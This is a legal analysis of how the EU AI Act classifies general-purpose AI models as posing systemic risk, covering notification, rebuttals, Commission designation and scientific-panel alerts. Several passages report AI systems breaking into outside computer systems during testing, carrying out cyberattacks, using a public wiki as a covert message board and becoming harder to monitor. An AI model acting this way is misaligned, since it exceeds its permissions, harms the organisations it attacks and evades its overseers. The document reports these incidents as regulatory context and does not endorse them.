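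Developers still have extra time, until 2 August 2027, for models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave that date after the Omnibus took effect. Developers that were training or planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025, for release later, got no extension. The Commission expected them to notify it within two weeks, by 16 August 2025. It accepted that some might need longer to put the more complex safety duties into practice, but it considered notification straightforward and wanted it "without any further delay".

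All versions from one pre-training run are the same model, so the extra time can apply to products that look new. If a developer released a model in July 2025 and fine-tuned it into a product with a new name in late 2026, the product would legally still be the old model. The European Commission confirms that the transition may apply to a release "happening now". A rival that released a product the same day, but from a 2026 pre-training run, should have notified the Commission around the time it planned that run, even though customers could not see this difference between the products.

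### Models that stay inside the company

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models still in research or development, and a company becomes a "provider" only when it puts a model on the market. But notification can be due before training starts. Taken literally, the Act would require a company to report a model before it counts as a general-purpose AI model and before the company counts as a provider.

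The most sensible reading is that a developer must notify the Commission in advance only if it intends to release the model in the EU. The Commission describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". If the exclusion applied to every model until its release, the words "it becomes known that it will be met" would have almost no use.

But a developer's intention to sell a model is hard to check and may change. A laboratory could train a model far above the threshold, use it for months to write code and run experiments, and only then decide whether to sell it. The issue became pressing in 2026. Gao reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) that models under test broke into outside computer systems, and that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the Act, complained that the EU had learned of one case from a company blog post.

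The European Commission's Guidelines treat a model used internally as placed on the market if the company uses it in processes essential for providing a product or service to others, or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that screens job applicants for its own developer would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether using a model to write code for the company's chatbot counts as an "essential" process.

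Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes outside these two categories, but systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) therefore treats the exemption as unavailable to them. This matters only if the model meets the Act's definition.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act covers most internal deployment, though it calls this an open question. The main obstacle is Article 2(1)(a), which covers AI systems that a company puts into service, which can include its own use, but covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. The paper responds that laboratories rarely use a model on its own but build it into a system with tools and permissions. Under recital 97, a model counts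 as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service.

Apollo Research accepts two limits, both of them exemptions in Article 2. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is deployed inside or outside the company. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research thinks the second exemption is narrow and might cover a model built to study how neural networks work, but not one that helps to develop the next commercial product.

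In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, Zhang Ying reads the definitions of model, provider and placing on the market together and concludes that release triggers the duties. This leaves it uncertain whether the duties cover a dangerous model that is still in internal testing.

Apollo Research has the better argument about a model that staff use every day in the company's business, since it is hard to call such a model a prototype. Zhang's doubts are more convincing for a model still being tested, because Article 2(8) supports them. The AI Office can expect to be notified of a model under test only if its developer already plans to bring it to the EU market.

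## How a developer can argue that its notified model poses no systemic risk

A developer can argue in its notification to the Commission that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. This option makes sense, because even Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, accept that some models trained with a lot of compute may pose minimal concerns.

Under Article 52(2) in the European Commission's consolidated text, a developer claiming that its model presents no systemic risks must give "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments fall short, Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject them, and the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

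The Act contains little more on the subject, so the Commission worked out the procedure in the Guidelines. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls the procedure a key contribution of the final text. The version the Commission put out for consultation in April 2025 covered systemic-risk models only where another company modified them.

### What a developer may argue

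Most developers that use this route will probably argue that their model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to such capabilities, so a model without them can't pose systemic risk. The European Commission considers this argument appropriate when the developer had to notify only because of the compute presumption and thinks the presumption is wrong about its model.

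The argument does not fit the wording of the Act well. Article 52(2) covers models that meet condition (a), which is having high-impact capabilities, so under a literal reading a developer would have to concede those capabilities before it could argue anything. The Commission in effect reads the article as also covering models that are only presumed to meet the condition. This reading is sensible, since a presumption that developers could not contest would be a fixed rule.

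A developer may also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission accepts that such cases may exist, but gives no example in the Guidelines, and it is hard to think of one. Having very few users would not be enough by itself, because the definition of systemic risk covers models with a wide reach *or* with foreseeable serious harm. A model with fifty users could still qualify if it could help one of them make a weapon.

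### Who has to prove what

The developer has to produce the evidence. If it disputes the presumption, the European Commission will ask whether its arguments are "manifestly calling into question" that presumption. The courts have already interpreted a similar phrase in EU platform law.

The Guidelines' word "manifestly", which does not appear in Article 52, makes the standard stricter because the developer loses close cases. But "calling into question" is an easier standard to meet than "demonstrate", the word used in the Act. On a natural reading of the Guidelines, the developer has to raise a doubt that is obvious from the file, but doesn't have to prove that its model is weaker than the leading ones. A court could still apply a stricter or looser standard.

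### The evidence

The developer should submit whatever it knows about the model's capabilities when it notifies. Notification often comes before training, so much of this will be forecasts. The European Commission mentions scaling analyses, in which a developer typically trains a series of smaller models, measures how their benchmark scores rise with compute, and extends the curve to the planned model. It also strongly advises developers to include anything else that bears on capabilities, such as:

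- the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the number of training examples
- the training techniques, and how the developer selected and processed the data
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or sound
- the tools it is expected to use, such as a web browser
- its context length, meaning how much material it can take in at once.

Tools and context length are easy to overlook. A model with mediocre scores on exam questions could still do a lot of damage if it can run code and read an entire codebase.

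Early notification puts the developer at a disadvantage here. If a developer notifies in January and plans to release its model in the autumn, the European Commission will compare it with the leading models in January, and the gap will look smaller than it is likely to be on release. In its answers to common questions, the Commission allows for new information that the developer sends after notifying. The developer can therefore replace forecasts with real scores, but it's unclear whether it can also ask for a comparison with newer models.

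### Why safeguards do not count

To get its model out of the systemic-risk class, a developer would have to show that the model poses no systemic risk even without safeguards. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to refuse questions about pathogens, installs a filter that blocks dangerous answers and turns away suspicious customers. The European Commission would consider the model still to present systemic risk, though at an acceptable level, so the model would stay in the class.

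The Commission takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems. According to Mondaq, its draft guidelines treat human oversight as a condition for complying with the high-risk rules, so having a person oversee a system doesn't remove it from the high-risk category.

The best reason for the rule is that a developer exempted because of its good safeguards would no longer have to meet the Article 55 duties. It could let the safeguards weaken, and it wouldn't have to report a serious incident if users got around them.

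The Commission could have exempted safe models on the condition that their safeguards stay in place. Developers must already notify the Commission again when the facts behind an exemption change, which could include removing a filter. But a filter that is still in place can stop working as attackers find new ways around it, and an exempt developer would have no duty under Article 55 to check whether it still works.

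Still, the rule removes one reward for building safer models. Two developers with equally capable models get the same legal status even if one has spent ten times as much on safety, and in practice a developer avoids the classification mainly by showing that its model is weak. The more careful developer benefits somewhat, because the European Commission lets it count its safeguards towards the risk mitigation that Article 55 requires, but it must still do the testing and reporting.

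The rule is hardest to apply to measures that limit what a model learns. If a developer removes virology papers from the training data, the model may never acquire the dangerous knowledge, and there is no safeguard to switch off afterwards. Removing the papers is a safety measure, but the resulting gap in the model's knowledge is also one of the "specific characteristics" that a developer can cite under Article 52(2). The Commission's answer on whether safety measures can count is "Generally, no", which leaves some room for exceptions. Even if a gap in virology knowledge counted, it would help with only one kind of risk, and the developer would still have to address hacking, manipulation and loss of control.

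### What the decision changes

The European Commission must give reasons for its decision. Before rejecting the developer's argument, it must let the developer see the file and respond to a draft decision. Neither Article 52 nor the Guidelines set a deadline for deciding.

The missing deadline matters because the developer's duties apply from the moment the model meets condition (a) and continue while the developer waits for a decision on its challenge. They also continue after a rejection. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer, with no backdating.

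The Commission's acceptance of a rebuttal isn't backdated, and the Commission seems to treat the presumption as binding until then. But if a model never had high-impact capabilities, it never met condition (a), and it's hard to see why its developer ever owed the heavier duties. If the Commission fined the developer for a breach that occurred before it accepted the rebuttal, the developer would have a decent argument in court.

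A developer whose argument has been accepted must notify the European Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it emerges that the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its acceptance. It can also designate the model later under the Annex XIII criteria, even if nothing was wrong with the original file. Where the evidence is uncertain, the Commission may set out conditions for a future reassessment in its decision.

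The Act offers no equally clear way to remove a model from the class if it falls behind after notification. Article 52(2) provides for arguments submitted "with" the notification, and the right to request a reassessment under Article 52(5) covers only models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. A developer that notified a frontier model in 2025 and finds it mediocre by 2027 would have no express right to have it removed and would depend on the Commission's willingness to consider new information.

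### A model at 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer plans a language model with 190 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The formula 6 × P × D gives about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Management approves the run in early January 2027, the developer notifies the Commission on 18 January, and a 60-day training run starts on 1 February. The developer expects the model to be well behind the current leading models and argues this in its notification. The benchmark scores below are invented.

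| What the developer submits | How the Commission would probably weigh it |
|---|---|
| Training compute of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, with the method of estimation | Helpful. This is only 2.3 times the threshold, and a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 |
| Forecast score on a hard coding test: 45%, plus or minus 8 points. The best current model scores 85% | Strong. Even the top of the range is 32 points behind |
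| Forecast score on a biology test: 70%, plus or minus 10 points. The best current model scores 78% | Weak. The top of the range is above the best model |
| Text only, short context, no use of tools | Helpful, if the developer has no plans to add tools |
| A description of the model's refusal training and filters | No weight in the classification, though useful for Article 55 |

The low compute figure wouldn't be enough by itself. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Out-Law that DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities can be reached with less compute. The Commission would therefore want evidence of what this model can do.

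The evidence on coding is about as clear as a forecast can be. Biology is more difficult because the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities doesn't specify whether a model must match the most advanced ones overall or only in one field. Requiring an overall match would favour this developer, but counting a match in one field makes more sense for safety, since a model that is mediocre at most things but equals the best at biology could pose one of the risks that worry the Commission most.

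The Commission would probably ask for more biology results, perhaps from a partly trained version of the model. If these were around 60%, it would have good grounds to accept the arguments. At 79% it would very likely reject them, because the doubt about the presumption would no longer be obvious.

The timing would also affect the developer's duties. At a steady pace, training passes 10^25 FLOP on 27 February, and the presumption applies from then on. If the Commission accepts the arguments on 12 April, the developer will have had the heavier duties for 44 days. If it accepts them before 27 February, those duties will presumably never begin.

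Even if the Commission accepted the argument, the developer would have to notify it again after a substantial change in the facts. This would happen if, for example, the developer gave the model a web browser in June and trained it further to reason at length, and its coding score rose from 45% to 75%.

### Whether any developer has tried

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any developer has made such a rebuttal, or that the Commission has accepted or rejected one. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, describes the AI Office's first year of dealings with developers but mentions no contested classification.

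This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The European Commission receives these files through EU SEND, a confidential platform, and Article 52 doesn't require it to publish its decisions on them. The article does require a public list of systemic-risk models, but the list wouldn't show which developers had objected. A model whose developer won would be missing, like one that never crossed the threshold, and a model whose developer lost would appear alongside those whose developers never objected.

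Many models should be candidates for this argument, since many of those just above the threshold are probably well behind the leading models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and others supported both revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already had such a mechanism in Article 52(2), so they apparently wanted more than it offers.

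## How the Commission designates a model on its own initiative

The European Commission can put a model in the systemic-risk class without waiting for the developer to notify it. Article 52(1) lets it designate models whose developers should have notified it but did not, and Article 52(4) lets it designate models that qualify under the Annex XIII criteria. Which power it uses affects when the developer's duties begin, whether the developer risks a fine for failing to notify, and how the developer can have the model removed from the class.

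### Models that the developer should have notified

Under Article 52(1), the Commission may designate a model "presenting systemic risks of which it has not been notified". Under the Commission's Guidelines, it can use this power if the model has high-impact capabilities and the developer broke its duty to notify.

When a model has already passed the compute threshold, designation confirms a status it already had. Suppose a model meant for the EU market passes 10^25 FLOP on 1 March 2027, its developer doesn't notify the Commission, and the Commission designates it on 1 October. By then the developer has owed the heavier duties for 214 days. The Commission could fine it for failing to notify, and also for any required testing or security work it failed to do in those seven months.

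A formal designation settles the model's status unless a court overturns it, so the developer can't keep answering questions about its safety work by disputing that the rules apply. The Commission can fine a developer for failing to notify even without designating the model, because that failure already breaches Article 52(1).

The Commission gained the power to designate models a year before it gained the power to fine developers. In the Guidelines, it said that from 2 August 2026 it would use fines against developers "not fully compliant on that date". A developer that should have notified the Commission in August 2025 and still hadn't a year later could therefore be fined, but one that notified late, for example in March 2026, probably won't be fined for the delay.

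The Act is worded more broadly than the Guidelines. Article 52(1) doesn't mention a breach, and recital 113, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, also covers models whose qualifying features "had either not been known" before. This could matter for a model that matches the best in the world but was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Read literally, Article 52(1) would let the Commission designate the model and backdate the duties to the day it matched them. Under the Guidelines, the model's developer doesn't have to notify, so the Commission could hardly allege a breach and would have to use Annex XIII instead.

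### Models that meet the Annex XIII criteria

Under Article 52(4), the Commission can designate a model if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. It can do so even if the developer estimated its compute correctly, stayed below the threshold and met all its duties. A recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, so a model doesn't have to meet all of them.

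The heavier duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision, but Article 52 provides no grace period. A company that had never planned for adversarial testing or incident reporting would have to start at once. Its only warning would be what it received while the Commission was preparing the decision.

The Commission could also use Article 52(4) where it suspects that a model crossed the compute threshold but can't prove it. Suppose outside researchers infer from benchmark scores that training took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates of this kind were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true figure could easily be 6.8 × 10^24, in which case the developer would have had nothing to notify. Designating the model under Annex XIII would avoid a dispute over compute, but the Commission would give up the backdated duties and the fine for failing to notify.

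### Reassessment

A developer whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask it to reassess the designation. Under Article 52(5), the developer must wait at least six months after the decision, and its request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. The Commission must take the request into account, but the article says only that it "may" reassess the model, and sets no deadline. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

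If the Commission designated a model on 1 October 2027, the provider could first request a reassessment on 1 April 2028. If the Commission upheld the designation on 1 July 2028, the provider could request another reassessment from 1 January 2029. Article 52(5) doesn't suspend the heavier duties in the meantime.

The developer's best new reason would often be that the most capable models have advanced and its own no longer matches them. This would help less if the Commission had designated the model mainly because of its reach. The developer would then want to show that the model's users had left.

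A mistake in the original decision is not a new reason. If the Commission miscounted a model's users, the developer has to challenge the decision in the EU courts. The rule is less clear when new evidence concerns old facts, for instance when researchers discover in 2028 that a benchmark the Commission relied on in 2027 was flawed. The developer could argue that the discovery is a new reason. But in its Guidelines the Commission expects reasons why the model "no longer presents systemic risks", which suggests that something about the model or the market must have changed.

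Developers can request reassessment only of models designated under Annex XIII, not of those designated under Article 52(1) or notified on time. This restriction makes some sense because Annex XIII designations rest on the Commission's own judgement, but models that entered by the other routes can become obsolete too.

### The routes compared

The Act doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof in a designation. The table assumes the usual principle that an authority must justify a decision against a company.

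| Route | Who starts it | Legal basis | Who bears the burden | When the heavier duties begin | How the developer can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Developer | Articles 51(1)(a) and 52(1) | Developer, if it wants the model left out | When the model meets condition (a) | Arguments sent with the notification; court action if the Commission rejects them |
| Designation of a model nobody notified | Commission | Articles 51(1)(a) and 52(1) | Commission, with the help of the compute presumption | When the model met condition (a), which is before the decision | Court action |
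| Designation under Annex XIII | Commission | Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) | Commission | When the Commission informs the developer | Request for reassessment after six months; court action |
| Designation after a qualified alert | Scientific panel | Articles 51(1)(b), 52(4) and 90(1)(a) | Commission, though the panel must give reasons for its alert | When the Commission informs the developer | Request for reassessment after six months; court action |

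### How the AI Office learns about models

The Commission can designate only models it knows about. Article 89 tasks the AI Office with monitoring whether developers comply. Much of this monitoring requires no special powers, because staff can read release announcements and benchmark rankings, as Epoch AI did to compile its list. These sources are enough to find candidates, but proving that a particular model crossed 10^25 FLOP usually requires the developer's own records.

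Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Annex XI requires a model's technical documentation to include the computing resources used in training, so a single request could reveal a model that the developer should have notified the Commission about.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from drawing up this documentation, under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. So whether a developer must record its compute can depend on the classification that the record would help to check. The Commission can still ask an exempt developer for its compute figures, but it may get an estimate made after the fact.

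According to KIberblick, the Commission can fine companies for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and for refusing access to a model.

**Evaluations.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself or have outside experts do it, either to check a developer's compliance when the information from Article 91 isn't enough or to investigate the systemic risks of models already in the class. The first ground adequately covers a suspected failure to notify. Neither ground fits as neatly when the Commission is considering an Annex XIII designation, because the developer may not have broken any rule and the model isn't in the class yet. A developer could object on that basis, and the Commission would presumably answer that it can't tell whether the developer has complied until it has evaluated the model.

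Even with access, the Commission still has to interpret the results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office still depends on developers' own definitions and criteria. In one of her examples, from the GPT-6 Astra report, OpenAI counted the model's refusals of dangerous requests in a capability test as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. Counting refusals as failures would have made the model look weaker. Martino Lena is writing about safety claims in general, but the same problem arises when a test compares models from different companies. Before relying on published scores for a designation, the Commission would have to check that both companies had scored refusals the same way.

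**Tips.** The AI Office has three reporting channels, and they differ in how useful they are for finding models that nobody notified:

- Companies that build products on a model can file a reasoned complaint against its developer under Article 89(2). They may notice that a model is unusually capable, but they rarely know how much compute went into it.
- Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use a whistleblower tool, which the Commission launched at the end of November 2025, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can write in any official EU language and remain anonymous.
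- Anyone can use the general complaint tool, but the European Commission describes it as a way to report developers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. It isn't designed for disputes about a model's classification.

The whistleblower tool is the most promising of these, because the people who know a model's training compute mostly work for its developer. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that this tool is also the only anonymous channel. People who use the general complaint tool must identify themselves so that the Commission can assess whether they are entitled to complain.

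In the Guidelines, the European Commission warns that developers that have not joined the code of practice may get more requests from the AI Office for information and for access to their models, because the office will know less about how they comply.

Before August 2026, the Commission could designate a model but could not force its developer to hand over the evidence.

### The first requests for information

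The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests followed two separate tracks.

Under the safety track, the Commission asked some developers of the "most advanced" models how they protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI, and how much access they give to outside evaluators. It also asked what they do with safety recommendations from outside and how they monitor a model's use after release.

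The Commission sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies, according to Euractiv. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. Some reports give "more than 30" as the total for all the requests, including those about safety. The number of companies that got safety questions isn't public.

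The names of the companies that received requests are not public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Virkkunen said that not every developer got a request, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. KIberblick, citing the news agency Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies without informal contact with the AI Office. The best-known laboratories may therefore have received no requests in August.

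The document was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU. A company that doesn't answer can expect another request, and the Commission can fine it if it ignores that one too.

The August requests look like a weak check on self-classification. Mätzler takes them to mean that the AI Office expects developers to have compared their models with the systemic-risk criteria by now. But the office sent the additional questions about Article 55 to developers of systemic-risk models, so it must already have had a view of who they were, presumably based largely on their own notifications. There is no report that it asked other developers to show that their models were below 10^25 FLOP. The copyright track reached a wider group, but the Commission picked those companies for missing summaries and unanswered questions, which have little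 to do with compute. A company that understated its compute but published its summary and answered the Commission's questions would have had no obvious reason to appear on either track.

The campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain want the EU to close this gap. In an open letter to EU leaders, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission could start verifying compute claims without new legislation by using Article 91 to request training records from a sample of developers that have not notified.

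### The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent further requests in the autumn, this time about particular incidents. By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI systems carried out cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Besides the Hugging Face hack, a Claude model had broken into three organisations during testing. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

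Uuk writes that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern how the companies handle risk, and nobody seems to doubt that their leading commercial models belong in the systemic-risk class.

The first serious dispute over where the systemic-risk class begins could arise in an enforcement case, without the Commission having designated a model. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents,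 because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. If the Commission goes ahead, it may have to show that a model still being tested already carried the duties of the systemic-risk class.

### No known designations and no public list

As of early December 2026, the Commission has not announced a designation under either power. It also doesn't appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. It mentioned neither a designation nor the list when it announced the start of enforcement in August, and its online edition of Article 52 links to the Guidelines but not to a list.

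The lack of designations may mean that the leading developers notify the Commission as they should. There is some evidence that OpenAI does. According to KIberblick, the Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Only developers of systemic-risk models must file such reports, so OpenAI probably accepts that it has at least one. But there would also be no designations if some developers had failed to notify and nobody had checked.

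A list would make it easier to tell. Researchers could compare it with their own estimates of training compute and ask about any missing models. It would also help companies that modify other developers' models, since their own duty to notify can depend on whether the original model is in the class.

Article 52(6) sets no deadline for the list. Trade secrets are a concern for models that developers notify before training, because an entry would reveal a company's plans to competitors. The Commission could leave those models out until their release. Trade secrets are a much weaker reason for leaving out models already on sale, at least if the list gives only the name of the model and its developer.

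## How the scientific panel can trigger a designation

The Commission can also designate a model under Article 52(4) after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

### The panel and its members

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the rules for the panel and puts Article 68 of the Act into practice. The panel can have up to 60 members, whom the European Commission selects after a public call for applications. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. If suitable candidates apply, the panel must include between one and three nationals of each country in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Nationals of these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel.

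Panel members may not work for a developer of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban covers only current ties, so former employees of AI companies can join. But applicants declare jobs, consultancy work and research funding from the past five years, along with current investments, on the form attached to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The Commission publishes the members' declarations.

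Applications to join the panel closed on 14 September 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June 2026, two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Most members, including Yoshua Bengio, work in academia. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. Under the regulation, the members recommend candidates for these two posts and the Commission makes the appointments.

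### How the panel prepares an alert

The European Commission's *Article 90* contains two grounds for an alert. The panel must have "reason to suspect" one of the following:

- **The risk ground, point (a):** the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level".
- **The classification ground, point (b):** the model meets the conditions in Article 51, the test for the systemic-risk class.

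Under Article 90(3), an alert must give reasons, describe the facts, name a contact point at the developer, and include anything else the panel considers relevant. The article doesn't require an estimate of training compute or a particular test score, so an alert could be based entirely on published benchmarks and panel members' own experiments.

The table follows an alert through to a possible designation, assuming a full panel of 60:

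| Step | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Start drafting | Members, on their own initiative | None |
| Hold a hearing with outsiders (optional) | The chair may ask for one if at least three members want it | None |
| Request a developer's documents (optional) | At least 20 members must authorise the request, then the AI Office assesses it | Two weeks for the AI Office |
| Adopt the alert | At least 31 members | None |
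| Investigate or close the alert | AI Office | Two weeks |
| Designate the model | Commission | None |

Getting the documents is probably the hardest step, because the panel can't demand anything from a developer directly. A rapporteur, the panel member in charge of a task, has to ask the AI Office and show that the panel can't do the work without them. If the office agrees, the Commission may send the developer a request under Article 91. The office must take trade secrets into account, and if it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.

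The Commission appoints the rapporteurs after consulting the chair, which makes it harder for members to pursue alerts they start themselves. Suppose two members notice that a new model matches the best in the world on several hard tests, although its training took only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. They can begin drafting an alert the same day, but they can't ask for the developer's records until the Commission has appointed a rapporteur for the task. Under the regulation, the Commission "may" appoint one but doesn't have to.

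Only the rapporteur and the contributors (normally two) can read what the developer sends, so the panel's other 57 members would have to vote on an alert without having seen its most important evidence.

The alert needs the support of a majority of all members, so missing the vote has the same effect as voting against it. The panel's rules of procedure might make a majority easier to reach through a "silence procedure", in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. The regulation requires these rules to be public, but they did not appear on the European Commission's page about the panel as updated on 5 November 2026.

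### What the AI Office must do with an alert

The panel sends the alert through a secure online interface. Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the AI Office must decide whether to start a request for information under Article 91, an evaluation of the model under Article 92, or a request under Article 93 that the developer take action, for instance to reduce a risk. If it chooses none, it closes the alert. The office can ask the panel for more information, and the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it. The decision may therefore take longer than two weeks.

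Before starting any of these measures, the AI Office must inform the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel then advise the Commission on the measures.

The measures that the European Commission lists in the regulation don't include designation, so the two-week deadline covers only the decision to investigate. If the published evidence were already strong enough for a designation, the AI Office wouldn't need any of the listed measures, and the regulation, read literally, would make it close the alert. Closing the alert shouldn't stop the Commission from designating the model, because Article 52(4) requires only that the designation follow an alert.

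The Commission has no duty to designate a model after an alert, however convincing. Articles 52(4) and 90(2) provide that it "may" act. It would also have to reach its own conclusion under the Annex XIII criteria, which an alert doesn't have to address.

### A mismatch between Articles 52 and 90

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 52(4) allows designation after an alert "pursuant to Article 90(1), point (a)", which is the risk ground. It omits the classification ground, even though a warning that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class seems the most natural reason to designate it.

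Other parts of the Act don't have this restriction. Article 51(1)(b) refers only to "a qualified alert". Recital 113, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models that "should possibly be classified" as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 163* mentions both grounds and treats them alike.

The restriction could be deliberate. A model can't meet condition (b) of Article 51 until the Commission has decided that it does, so an alert that a model already meets the conditions in Article 51 has to be about condition (a), high-impact capabilities. If the developer should have notified the Commission of such a model and didn't, the Commission can designate it under Article 52(1) without using Article 52(4). On this reading, an alert on the classification ground leads to Article 52(1), and an alert on the risk ground leads to Article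 52(4).

This works well for a model that secretly crossed the compute threshold, but badly for the model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Guidelines, its developer has no duty to notify, so the Commission would have to use Article 52(4). But the panel's evidence would be about capabilities, which belong under the classification ground. Outside experts are especially useful for models like this because the Commission will not learn about them from a notification.

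A drafting mistake is the more likely explanation, since the Act has another wrong reference to the panel's rules. The European Commission's *Article 91* refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but that paragraph, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, is about who can be a member. The tasks are in Article 68(3), which the implementing regulation cites. The Digital Omnibus didn't correct either reference.

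The mismatch should make little difference in practice, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative under the same criteria. It can use the information in an alert on the classification ground and cite its own initiative as the legal basis. The heavier duties would begin on the same day, and the developer would have the same right to request a reassessment.

The Commission would run a legal risk only if it expressly based a designation on an alert that cited the classification ground alone. The developer could then argue in court that Article 52(4) doesn't allow this. The panel can help prevent this by citing both grounds when it has evidence for both. But the risk ground requires a concrete danger, such as the model's ability to help someone attack a hospital's computers. High benchmark scores alone probably wouldn't be enough.

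### What an alert adds

The Commission can designate a model without an alert from the panel, so an alert's main legal value is in supporting an investigation. Without one, the developer of a model below the compute threshold could object to being investigated on the ground that it hasn't broken any rule. After an alert on either ground, Article 90(2) lets the Commission request information and evaluate the model "for the purpose of assessing the matter". A developer might argue that the conditions in Articles 91 and 92 still apply, but that reading would leave the quoted phrase with very little effect.

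The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer under Article 91(3). The panel must need the information for its tasks, which include advising on classification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission could therefore ask about a model's capabilities even if it does not suspect the developer of a breach.

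The panel also brings expertise that a small regulator would struggle to hire. It has more members than the AI Office's unit for advanced models. In its call for applicants, the European Commission sought specialists in biological and chemical risks, offensive hacking and verifying claims about compute.

The panel's members have other jobs, and the European Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. A scientist who spends a month on an unrequested alert gets travel costs at most. Members therefore have little financial incentive to look for what the office has missed, which the panel is supposed to do.

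The AI Office also has considerable influence over how the panel works. It runs the panel's secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat proposes the panel's rules of procedure and must agree to them. The office also decides whether to support the panel's requests for documents, and it judges the panel's alerts. The members' independence from AI companies is well protected, but they depend on the AI Office for much of what they would need to criticise it for failing to act.

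An alert leaves a record, so if the AI Office closed one and the model later contributed to a disaster, the Commission would have to explain why it had ignored a warning that at least 31 of its own experts supported. This should make officials careful about closing alerts.

The record may not be very visible, though. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses a document request and to report regularly to the AI Board on such requests, but it sets no similar duties when the office closes an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and other sensitive information, but the regulation doesn't specify whether an alert counts as either. The Commission could fix much of this by publishing a short notice whenever it closes an alert, leaving out the model's name if necessary.

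### No known alerts so far

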